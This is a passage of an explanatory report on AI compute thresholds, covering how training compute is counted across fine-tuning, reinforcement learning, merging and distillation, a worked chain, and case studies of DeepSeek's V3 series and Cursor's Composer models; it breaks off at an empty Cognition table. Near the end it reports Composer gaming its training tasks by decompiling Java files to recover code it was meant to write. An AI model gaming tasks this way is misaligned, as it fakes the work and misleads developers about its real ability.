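# Reaching frontier AI capability through many small training steps

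## What a compute threshold counts and how small steps add up

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a law or a company's own policy places duties on whoever trains an AI model. These duties can include notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model from theft. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the first threshold in force was in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order, but the European Union and some US states now have thresholds.

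Compute thresholds work best when one company trains one model in one very large run, but many models are developed in several steps. For example, one company releases a model for anyone to download, another trains it further, a third combines the result with a closely related model, and a fourth adds software that lets it browse the web and run code. Each step may use only a fraction of the computation at which the duties begin. Whether such a series can produce a highly capable model, and whether anyone would then have duties for it, depends partly on how much small steps can improve a model and partly on how the rules add them up.

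### Training compute and why regulators use it

The unit is the FLOP, a floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step by a computer. Training compute is the total number of FLOP spent on training a model. A language model stores what it learns in parameters, numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. So for a model with P parameters and D training tokens,

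C ≈ 6 × P × D.

Meta trained Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore roughly 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, applies the same formula to a later round of training on the same model and gets about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 1% of the first run.

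A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they actually reached. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, accepts either method and asks for an estimate accurate to within 30%. That allowance is not especially generous, since the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average when Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates.

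Regulators care about what a model can do, and they use training compute as a proxy for it. The proxy relies on scaling laws, which relate training compute to a model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks, though less smoothly. Heim and Koessler (2024) make the fullest case for the proxy in *Training Compute Thresholds*. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities, and calculate it before release. A cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's code or data. Compute also tracks the cost of training. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, so thresholds at those levels would not cover most universities and small firms. They also think a threshold is hard to evade, because a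 developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model.

Small steps somewhat weaken the claim that a compute threshold is hard to dodge, because a developer who starts from someone else's model gets a great deal of capability without using the compute that went into training it. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a very crude proxy for risk and want it used only as a first filter, followed by tests of the model.

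The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. California's and New York's laws on frontier models start at 10^26 FLOP. "Frontier" here means the most capable models at a given time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that frontier training compute grows four- to fivefold a year; in April 2025 there were already about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. A fixed threshold therefore falls further behind the frontier every year. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that in April 2026 the European Commission had still not committed to updating its threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

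There is no agreed standard for which computation belongs in the total. Most published estimates cover only pre-training, the first large training run, which produces the base model. Heim and Koessler would also count only pre-training. They argue that the scaling laws describe pre-training, that later training adds little to the total, and that measuring again after every modification would be a heavy burden for little gain. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that contributes directly to updating the final model's parameters, with exceptions. If only pre-training counts, later training steps cannot put a model over a threshold, no matter how many there are or how much they improve its abilities.

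### The kinds of step

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on less data than the first run. It uses the same arithmetic as pre-training, so the formula above still applies. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pre-training compute. The largest share they knew of was about 14%, excluding one small robotics model.

Compute is harder to count in reinforcement learning, where a model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) splits this compute into generating the attempts, updating the parameters and scoring the results. Scoring takes almost no compute when a simple program can check an answer, but much more when a second model has to judge it. *Thomson* (2026) reports that the developers of Thomson 1, a family of models produced by continual training, used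 32 extra chips for judging throughout each reinforcement-learning stage and included them in their total. A developer who counted only the parameter updates would report a smaller total for the same training.

The compute used for reinforcement learning has also grown. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) puts it at 3.75% of pre-training compute for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model, and notes that it increased more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3. Erben and colleagues cite about 20% of the whole budget for all training after pre-training of DeepSeek-R1, the companion model. These figures don't necessarily conflict, since they cover different models and different stretches of training. Heim and Koessler's argument that later training adds very little to total compute was stronger in 2024 than it is now.

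Merging combines the parameters of two or more trained models into one, for instance by averaging them. The merging itself needs almost no computation. A rule has to specify how much of the parents' training compute counts toward the merged model, and Erben and colleagues warn that this inherited compute can accumulate without a proportional rise in capability.

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. This uses compute to train the teacher, generate the teacher's outputs, and train the student. Training the teacher normally takes by far the most compute, and another company may have done it long before.

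A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts without changing its parameters. It adds no training compute, but it uses extra compute each time somebody runs the system.

### Passing the line and passing the frontier

Training a model in many small steps raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the compute of all the steps, added together, crosses the threshold. The second is whether the finished model can match or beat the frontier while that total stays below the threshold.

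*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) gives an example of a bookkeeping gap. A developer has a model just under the threshold and wants a better one. Training a new model from scratch would cross the threshold, but the developer could instead put a lot of additional compute into fine-tuning the old one. Under Biden's executive order, it was unclear whether that compute counted. A clear rule about fine-tuning would close this gap, but it would not make total compute a reliable measure of ability. A model might cross 10^25 FLOP after years of added training and still be mediocre by current standards, or stop at 7 × 10^24 FLOP and perform like a much larger model.

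Heim and Koessler expected later improvements to be incremental and unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling, partly because some techniques work better on models that are already large. Pistillo and Villalobos likewise say that fine-tuning mostly adjusts general capabilities and seldom raises them much. Both judgements predate much of the growth in reinforcement learning, so they are weaker evidence about a chain of training steps in 2026 than about one in 2023.

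To put improvements on the same scale as compute, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance p on some test.
2. Measure the performance p\* of a model that had the same compute C and also has the enhancement.
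3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p\*.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

In one case, researchers used human judgements of every step in mathematical solutions to train a second model to check them. An earlier version of the checker had learned only from whether the final answer was right. The change raised the score on a mathematics test by about 8 percentage points. On the same test, 200 times more pre-training compute had raised the score by 20 points. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, an 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying pre-training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

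The measure is rough. Each estimate applies to one test and one model size, so a gain in arithmetic may not carry over to chemistry. Estimates are also inflated when extra compute hardly improves scores on the test. On one mathematics benchmark, the straight-line method produced a gain of 1,200,000, and Davidson and colleagues considered some of their estimates implausibly high.

Suppose a developer applies three enhancements, each with a gain of 3. If the gains multiply, the total gain is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. A base model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP would then perform like one trained with about 1.6 × 10^26, though its recorded compute might hardly have changed. This multiplication is the reason for concern about small steps, but it depends on the three enhancements fixing different weaknesses, which they often won't. If better training data and repeated attempts both repair the same careless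 errors, whichever is applied second has fewer errors left to fix. If the second and third enhancements are each worth only √3 (about 1.7) once the first is in place, the total gain falls from 27 to 9, and the same base model would perform like one trained with 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

Davidson and colleagues suspected that the combined gain falls well short of the product of the individual gains, but they had little data to test this, and the data were mixed. For Minerva, Google's mathematics model, they estimated a gain of 5 from fine-tuning on each of two tests. When the model also answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer, the gain rose to 12 on one test but only to 6 on the other. There was no figure for the repeated answers alone, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to overlap. In AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, researchers added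 six techniques one after another to a one-billion-parameter model. The share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.4% after the first five and was 12.2% after the sixth.

### The worked chain

The table below compares the counting rules by applying each to the same invented chain of training steps, with a different company taking each step. Amounts are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the European threshold is 10. The third column adds up the compute across a model's lineage (the record of which models it came from), counting each ancestor once.

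| Step | Compute of the step | Total for the resulting model | Compute of the step, US version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A trains and releases an open-weight base model, which anyone can download | 6.0 | 6.0 | 60 |
| B trains A's model further | 1.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| C applies reinforcement learning to B's model | 1.8 | 9.3 | 18 |
| D fine-tunes a second copy of B's model | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12 |
| D merges that copy with C's model | 0 | 10.5 | 0 |
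| E distils from a closed teacher into D's merged model | 0.5 | 11.0 | 5 |
| F adds a scaffold | 0 | 11.0 | 0 |

E's 0.5 consists of 0.4 for training the student and 0.1 for running the teacher to generate the data. The table leaves out the 2 × 10^26 FLOP, or 200 units, used to train the teacher. Including them would bring the total to 211.

The chain ends at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold, though every step after A's uses less than a third of the compute of A's run. No company uses more than 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP, so if each counted only its own compute, all six would conclude that they were under the threshold.

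The model crosses the line at D's merge, and by how much depends on how D counts the training. Adding the 9.3 for C's model to the 8.7 for D's fine-tuned copy gives 18.0, but this counts the 7.5 units for B's model twice, because both models descend from it. Subtracting 7.5 leaves 10.5, the sum of the four separate pieces of training (6.0 + 1.5 + 1.8 + 1.2). If shared training were counted twice, merging two barely altered copies of A's model would give just over 12 and cross the line with practically no new training. To avoid double counting, D has to know the whole lineage, and a model downloaded from the internet may not come with that information.

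The later steps are small next to A's run but large by the standards of ordinary fine-tuning. B, C and D each use between 20% and 30% as much compute as A. If every later company had used the more typical 1%, or 0.06 units, it would have taken 67 of them to raise the total from 6.0 to 10. So a sum of small steps crosses a threshold mainly when the base model is already near it or when the steps are fairly large. Steps that use little compute but produce large gains barely change the sum, though they matter to the question of ability.

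A total of 11.0 is also close enough to the threshold for measurement error to matter. If E estimated its model's compute in good faith at 9.0, the true figure would still be within the 30% margin of error that the European Commission allows.

The last column shows the chain for the American thresholds, with every step ten times as large and the teacher unchanged. The total becomes 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the chain again crosses the threshold, here 10^26, at D's merge. The teacher's training took about 18 times as much compute as the whole chain in the European version, but takes a little less than twice as much in this one.

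## A year of small steps on one DeepSeek base model

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released the open-weight model V3 in December 2024 and spent the next year building better models on the same base. This series is a real counterpart to the worked chain, except that one company took every step. DeepSeek published compute figures for many of the steps, and by December 2025 these added up to about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the European threshold. The last model in the series, V3.2-Speciale, matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro in competition mathematics but was well behind it on tests of knowledge.

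### What DeepSeek did at each step

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any given token, so P in the compute formula is 37 billion. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. DeepSeek then used 119,000 GPU hours to train the model to handle longer texts and only 5,000 for post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning). At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, the total cost is $5.576 million, a much-disputed figure that leaves out earlier research and test runs.

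In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1-Zero, which it had made from the V3 base by reinforcement learning alone. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *DeepSeek-R1*, which later appeared in *Nature*. At each training step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, mostly in mathematics, programming, science and logic. Simple rules scored each answer for correctness and for keeping to a set format; nothing scored the reasoning itself. The training method then compared each answer's reward r with the rewards of the other answers to the same question:

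A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and each correct answer earns 1 while each wrong one earns 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about +1.7 for each correct answer and about −0.6 for each wrong one. Over 10,400 such steps, the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

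R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the V3 base on a few thousand cleaned-up examples of R1-Zero's reasoning and applied reinforcement learning. The resulting model wrote about 600,000 correct solutions, to which DeepSeek added 200,000 examples of other kinds. DeepSeek then started again from the V3 base, fine-tuned it on all 800,000 examples and applied more reinforcement learning. R1-Zero therefore contributed to R1 only through its outputs, not its parameters.

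DeepSeek then released two updates with much less documentation. V3-0324, released in March 2025, improved the ordinary chat model, which answers without long reasoning. R1-0528, released in May, improved the reasoning model. On the Hugging Face page *DeepSeek-R1-0528*, DeepSeek attributes the improvement to more compute and better algorithms in post-training but gives no amounts.

V3.1 combined the chat and reasoning models into one. DeepSeek again started from the original V3 base and repeated the long-text training with far more data. It used 630 billion tokens to extend the context window to 32,000 tokens, then 209 billion to extend it to 128,000.

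Liu, Mei and colleagues (2025) describe the last step in *DeepSeek-V3.2*. They trained the V3.1 base on another 945.8 billion tokens to use sparse attention, in which the model processes each token using 2,048 selected earlier tokens instead of all of them. They then used large amounts of reinforcement learning to train separate specialists from this new base in fields such as mathematics, programming and web search. The specialists generated training data for a single model, which was slightly weaker than each specialist in its own field until a final round of reinforcement learning closed the gap. DeepSeek also trained a variant, V3.2-Speciale, only on reasoning tasks and with a weaker penalty for long answers.

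In the table below, compute is in units of 10^24 FLOP, and the running total includes only steps with a published amount. The AIME columns show the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

| Model | What DeepSeek did | Published amount | Compute | Running total | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| V3 (Dec 2024) | Pre-training, long-text training, brief post-training | 14.8 trillion tokens; 2.788 million GPU hours; $5.576 million | 3.3 | 3.3 | 39.2 | 22 |
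| R1-Zero (Jan 2025) | Reinforcement learning on the V3 base | 101,000 GPU hours; $202,000 | 0.12 | 3.4 | 77.9 | – |
| R1 (Jan 2025) | Two rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 46,000 GPU hours; $92,000 | 0.06 | 3.5 | 79.8 | 75 |
| V3-0324 (Mar 2025) | Update of the chat model | None | Unknown | 3.5 | 59.4 | 51.3 |
| R1-0528 (May 2025) | More post-training of the reasoning model | None | Unknown | 3.5 | 91.4 | 87.5 |
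| V3.1 (Aug 2025) | Long-text training on the V3 base, then post-training | 839 billion tokens; nothing on post-training | 0.19 + unknown | 3.7 | 93.1 | 88.4 |
| V3.2 (Dec 2025) | Continued pre-training, specialists, combined model | 945.8 billion tokens; post-training above 10% of pre-training cost | 0.21 + at least 0.33 | 4.2 | – | 93.1 |
| V3.2-Speciale (Dec 2025) | Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks only | None | Unknown | 4.2 | – | 96.0 |

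The scores come from several rounds of testing, so small differences between rows mean little. For example, Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V3-0324* page lists the original V3 at 39.6% on AIME, not 39.2%. Guo and colleagues report 75% for R1 on AIME 2025, while NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-R1-0528 Overview* gives 70%.

### Adding up the compute

For V3's pre-training, the formula gives

C ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

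which is a third of the European threshold. V3.1's 839 billion tokens come to 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP in the same way, and V3.2's continued pre-training to 2.1 × 10^23.

DeepSeek published GPU hours instead of total tokens for R1-Zero and R1. V3's pre-training achieved about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU hour (3.3 × 10^24 divided by 2.664 million). At that rate, R1-Zero's 101,000 hours come to about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP and R1's 46,000 hours to about 0.6 × 10^23. These estimates are probably too high, because chips run less efficiently when a model is generating answers than during pre-training.

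Liu and colleagues put V3.2's post-training budget at more than 10% of the pre-training cost, but elsewhere they apply the same figure to reinforcement learning alone. They don't give an absolute number, and they don't specify whether the pre-training cost refers to V3's original run or whether the budget includes the specialists. If it refers to the original run, post-training used at least 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 266,000 GPU hours, compared with 5,000 GPU hours for V3's own post-training.

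The total of 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP includes R1-Zero and R1, which are on a side branch. The training that shaped V3.2's own parameters used about 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Which sum matters legally depends partly on whether a regulator treats one developer's successive versions as the same model.

Neither sum includes V3-0324, R1-0528, the post-training of V3.1 or the separate training of V3.2-Speciale, because DeepSeek published no figures for them. To bring the total to 10^25 FLOP, these steps would have needed another 5.8 × 10^24, almost 1.8 times as much as V3's pre-training. That is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's statement in December 2025 that its post-training budget was over 10% of its pre-training budget.

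The formula is a larger source of error. It ignores attention, the part of the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which takes a lot of compute in long texts. The increases that DeepSeek reports for V3.1 imply that the original V3's long-text training covered about 126 billion tokens. That training took 119,000 GPU hours, roughly five times as many per token as pre-training. If the later long-text training used as much compute per token, the total would be about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. This is too high for V3.2, because sparse attention is designed to reduce that compute, but even the higher figure is well under the European threshold.

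### What the small steps added

The published steps after V3 used a little over a quarter as much compute as V3's pre-training. Most of the improvement in mathematics came from R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, which used less than 4% as much compute as pre-training and added 62 percentage points on AIME 2024.

The size of this gain depends on the starting point. The 15.6% score comes from the raw base model, which had never learned to answer questions in the required format. The finished chat version of V3 scored 39.2%, which would make the gain 39 points. But the chat version isn't a clean baseline either, because *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that DeepSeek had already trained it on reasoning from an early R1-series model.

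Compute was a poor guide to what a step achieved. By these estimates, V3.2's continued pre-training used more compute than R1-Zero, but DeepSeek didn't intend it to raise test scores. When Liu and colleagues gave the old and new bases the same post-training, the two models performed about equally on standard tests and in users' votes. The benefit was that the new base needed less compute to process long texts, which also reduces the compute needed for further reinforcement learning. Under a rule that adds up FLOP, this step would count as more significant than the one that produced R1-Zero.

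The steps that turned R1-Zero into R1 also show this mismatch. They raised the AIME 2024 score by only 1.9 points, and after the first round of fine-tuning the model scored 59.0%, far below R1-Zero. But R1 was much better at other things. It scored 92.3% on Arena-Hard, where another model judges answers to difficult user requests, compared with 53.6% for R1-Zero. On Aider-Polyglot, a test of editing code in several programming languages, it scored 53.3%, compared with 12.2%. These steps fixed weaknesses that reinforcement learning on mathematics had not fixed, and successive gains add up best when later steps do this.

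R1-0528's gain on AIME 2025, from 70% or 75% to 87.5%, came partly from using more compute for each answer. PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Upgrades AI Reasoning Model to Rival OpenAI and Google* reports that the model used an average of 23,000 tokens per AIME question, up from 12,000. As with a scaffold, this extra compute is not part of training compute. The model also improved in independent testing. According to The Decoder, the testing company Artificial Analysis raised its overall score for the model from 60 to 68, about the same jump as between OpenAI's o1 (62) and o3 (70).

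### How much the base already contained

DeepSeek gives the base model much of the credit. Guo and colleagues write that V3's pre-training data contained a lot of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, so the base could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select and strengthen. Some web pages in that data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it didn't add them deliberately, but V3 may have learned from them.

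The choice of base model also made a large difference. Guo and colleagues applied the same kind of reinforcement learning, with nearly the same settings, to a 32-billion-parameter base model from the Chinese company Alibaba. That model reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, against R1-Zero's 77.9%. Training the same smaller model on R1's answers worked better than applying reinforcement learning to it. The GPU hours used for R1-Zero's extra training therefore understate what its ability required, because the result depended on a base model that had taken about 26 times as many GPU hours to train.

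Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities at all or only makes existing ones more reliable. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem only 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. If reinforcement learning merely makes rare successes common, the trained model should clearly outperform the base model when each gets one try (k = 1), and the gap should close as the number of tries, k, grows.

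*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) is the best-known experiment on the sceptical side. It compared base models with their reinforcement-trained versions across several model families, sizes, training algorithms and tests. All the lines of reasoning the trained models used were already present in the base models. The trained models also could no longer solve some problems for which the base models could still find a correct solution.

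The training method helps explain this. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they earn the same reward for correctness, so every difference from the mean in the formula for A is zero and the model learns nothing about how to solve that question. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 answers has about a 15% chance of including at least one correct answer. At 0.1%, the chance is under 2%. DeepSeek worked within this limit when it trained V3.2 by keeping, from one set of artificial tasks, only those that the model could solve at least once in 100 attempts. But as a model improves on problems it sometimes solves, harder ones may come within reach, so a long enough run could in principle end far from where it started.

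*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) is the strongest evidence on the other side. Its method uses repeated attempts to find problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model can solve. A teacher then gives guidance on those problems, and reinforcement learning strengthens the new reasoning. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 on base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, so the trained models solved problems that the base models had missed in 256 attempts.

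Both experiments rely on pass@k, an imperfect measure of what a model can do. It can understate a model's ability, since a model that fails 256 times might succeed on the 300th attempt. It can also overstate a base model's ability by counting lucky guesses. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would have about a 23% chance of including the right one.

The two results also conflict less than they appear to, because the 2026 method used help from a teacher. Together they suggest that reinforcement learning alone mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do occasionally, and that outside guidance can take it further. A developer working in small steps can use both, so the sceptical result doesn't set a firm limit on what such a chain can achieve.

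The distinction matters less to someone using the model. A correct answer that turns up once in a hundred attempts is of little use unless there is a way to recognise it. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering. When they sampled 64 answers to each AIME 2024 problem and took the most common one, its score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's score to 77.9% on a single attempt, a large practical improvement however much of that ability was latent in the base model.

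### Mathematics scores and the distance to the frontier

The year's progress was narrower than AIME scores alone suggest. In the eleven months between R1 and V3.2, scores on AIME 2025 rose from about 75% to 93.1%, while scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, rose from 84.0% to 85.0%. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers, but training on such problems doesn't teach a model many new facts.

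AIME scores also failed to reflect some progress. R1-0528 and V3.1 differed by less than one point on AIME 2025. But on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, DeepSeek reports 44.6% for R1-0528 and 66.0% for V3.1, and V3.2 later reached 73.1%. By then DeepSeek had built large collections of practice tasks, including about 25,000 in software and 50,000 in web search. The gains were fairly specific to the kind of task practiced. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on artificial tool-use tasks improved scores on separate tests of tool use, while training only on code and search did not.

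V3.2 performed close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. It scored 93.1% on AIME 2025 against GPT-5's 94.6%, and 82.4% against 85.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It did better than GPT-5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work (46.4% to 35.2%), and worse on MCP-Mark, which tests the use of outside tools (38.0% to 50.9%). These figures come from DeepSeek's report.

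V3.2 compares less favorably with Gemini 3 Pro, released the month before. V3.2-Speciale scored 96.0% on AIME 2025 and Gemini scored 95.0%, a difference of less than one problem in a year's set of 30. Speciale scored lower on GPQA Diamond, with 85.7% to Gemini's 91.9%, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields, with 30.6% to 37.7%. It also needed more computation to get similar results. The two models had almost identical ratings on problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, but Speciale used 77,000 tokens per problem and Gemini used 22,000.

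Speciale also reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and International Olympiad in Informatics. These results required a lot of computation at test time. For each informatics problem, DeepSeek generated 500 candidate programs, filtered them and submitted 50, the contest maximum. In mathematics, the model repeatedly checked and revised its own proofs. The results are therefore evidence of what the model could do with a large computing budget and some extra software, more than of what training alone had achieved.

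Liu and colleagues observed that the gap between open and closed models seemed to be widening on complex tasks. They attributed V3.2's narrower knowledge to "fewer total training FLOPs" than the leading closed models had, and planned to fix it with more pre-training. This partly supports the case for compute thresholds, since a developer with strong reasons to get more from an old base model concluded that it needed a bigger pre-training run. But the support is limited to broad knowledge, because a series of models at around 4 × 10^24 FLOP had caught up with the frontier in mathematics and competitive programming.

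### DeepSeek's next base model

DeepSeek moved to a new base model in 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the largest version, V4-Pro, set a new record for open models on general knowledge but trailed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller V4-Flash did well in mathematics and coding, but even after post-training it was far behind V4-Pro on knowledge. DeepSeek had expected this because larger models retain more from pre-training.

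A new base model can bring better pre-training data as well as a larger size. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later base model that performs as well as V4-Pro's while using far fewer parameters per token, and DeepSeek credits part of the improvement to better pre-training data. Developers who keep building on an old base can add some of that data through continued pre-training, as DeepSeek did with long documents for V3.1, but they keep the old model's size and most of what it learned from the old data.

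## Companies that train further on other companies' open models

DeepSeek took every step in its series itself. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Beijing startup Moonshot AI. Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026 and did not at first name the base model. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that the company confirmed it after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an answer. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced a statement in which Moonshot congratulated Cursor and called the arrangement an authorized commercial partnership.

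### How much of the compute was Cursor's

Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model and the rest from Cursor's own training. That would mean Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead reports the remark as a quarter of the "pretraining", which would exclude reinforcement learning. Cursor's later figures fit the first reading better, since its product page, *Composer*, attributes 85% of the compute for the next version, Composer 2.5, to Cursor's own further training and reinforcement learning.

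Cursor gives no amounts in FLOP, but Moonshot's token counts allow a rough estimate. Moonshot trained the original Kimi K2, which uses 32 billion parameters per token, on 15.5 trillion tokens. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Moonshot then made K2.5 by training K2's base on about 15 trillion more. The formula gives

C ≈ 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (3.05 × 10^13) = 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

Applying Cursor's percentages to this figure gives the following amounts, in units of 10^24 FLOP:

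| Model | Moonshot's training | Cursor's training | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Composer 2 | 5.9 | 18 | 23 |
| Composer 2.5 | 5.9 | 33 | 39 |

The percentages could refer to FLOP, GPU hours or money. If they refer to GPU hours, the compute estimates for Cursor are probably too high, as with R1-Zero and R1. But Cursor's own training on Composer 2 would fall below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP only if the estimate were 1.8 times too high, and its training on Composer 2.5 only if the estimate were more than three times too high.

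Composer 2 was a large step. Its base used almost exactly as much compute as company A's model in the worked chain, but Cursor's training was about twelve times the size of company B's and probably crossed the European threshold without counting the base. Composer 2 is therefore good evidence that a company can start from an open model below the threshold and end up well above it, but poor evidence that many small steps can add up to the same result.

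### What the training added

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (Chan, Shalaby and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor chose and trained its base model. Cursor compared Kimi K2.5 with two other open models, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on programming knowledge, tracking a file through many edits, and predicting Cursor's own code. It then trained Kimi on a large, mostly code dataset, first in sequences of 32,000 tokens and later of up to 256,000, and finished this stage with a short round of fine-tuning. After that, it used reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, giving the model the same tools it would have in real ones.

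The DeepSeek case left open whether the gains from such steps multiply or overlap. Chan and colleagues ran one test of this on a smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family. They gave three copies of the model different amounts of extra pre-training on code, then put each through the same round of reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards afterwards. The earlier step made the later one more productive in this test, but three copies of one small model are thin evidence for a general rule.

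The table compares Composer 2 with its base and with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, then one of the strongest closed models. Scores are percentages.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figure | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4, run by Cursor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 | 63.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 66.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 76.8 |

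The gain is 25 points on Cursor's own test, 11 to 14 on Terminal-Bench, and from under one point to almost nine on SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests bug fixing in several programming languages. Cursor took the CursorBench tasks from its engineers' real work, so they are less likely to have leaked into training data than most public test problems. They are also larger, with a median of 181 changed lines against 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench. But they resemble the tasks Cursor trained the model on, and they use the same software. On Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.4 was 75.1%, more than 13 points above Composer 2. Composer 2 was close to the frontier at Cursor's kind of programming and somewhat behind it elsewhere, even on other coding tasks.

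Chan and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning can create new abilities, which sceptics dispute. During training, the model's average score rose, and so did its best score over several attempts. They conclude that the model learned to solve more problems, instead of just solving the old ones more reliably. This is modest evidence against the sceptics, because when the number of attempts is small, a model that has only become more reliable will also do better on its best attempt.

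To train Composer 2.5, Cursor started again from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. In one kind of task, a model deletes a feature from a working program, and Composer has to rebuild it so that the program's tests pass. Composer sometimes avoided the work, for instance by decompiling Java files to recover the code it was supposed to write. By Cursor's figures, Composer 2.5 scored 69.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 61.7%, and 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, up from 73.7%.

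Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-1.7* that Cursor's competitor Cognition measured only 71.6% for Composer 2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual. This falls short of Cursor's own score by more than the improvement Cursor claims over Composer 2, so the size of that improvement is doubtful. Composer 2.5 did do well in outside testing, placing third in a ranking of coding agents by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

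### Cognition's coding models

Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, used several base models in 2026. It publishes scores before and after its own training but not the compute it used, so these cases help in judging capability but not in adding up FLOP. FrontierCode is Cognition's own test of software engineering, and version 2.0 is much harder than 1.1.

| Model | Base | Test | Base score | Score after Cognition's training |
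|---|---|---|---:|---:|
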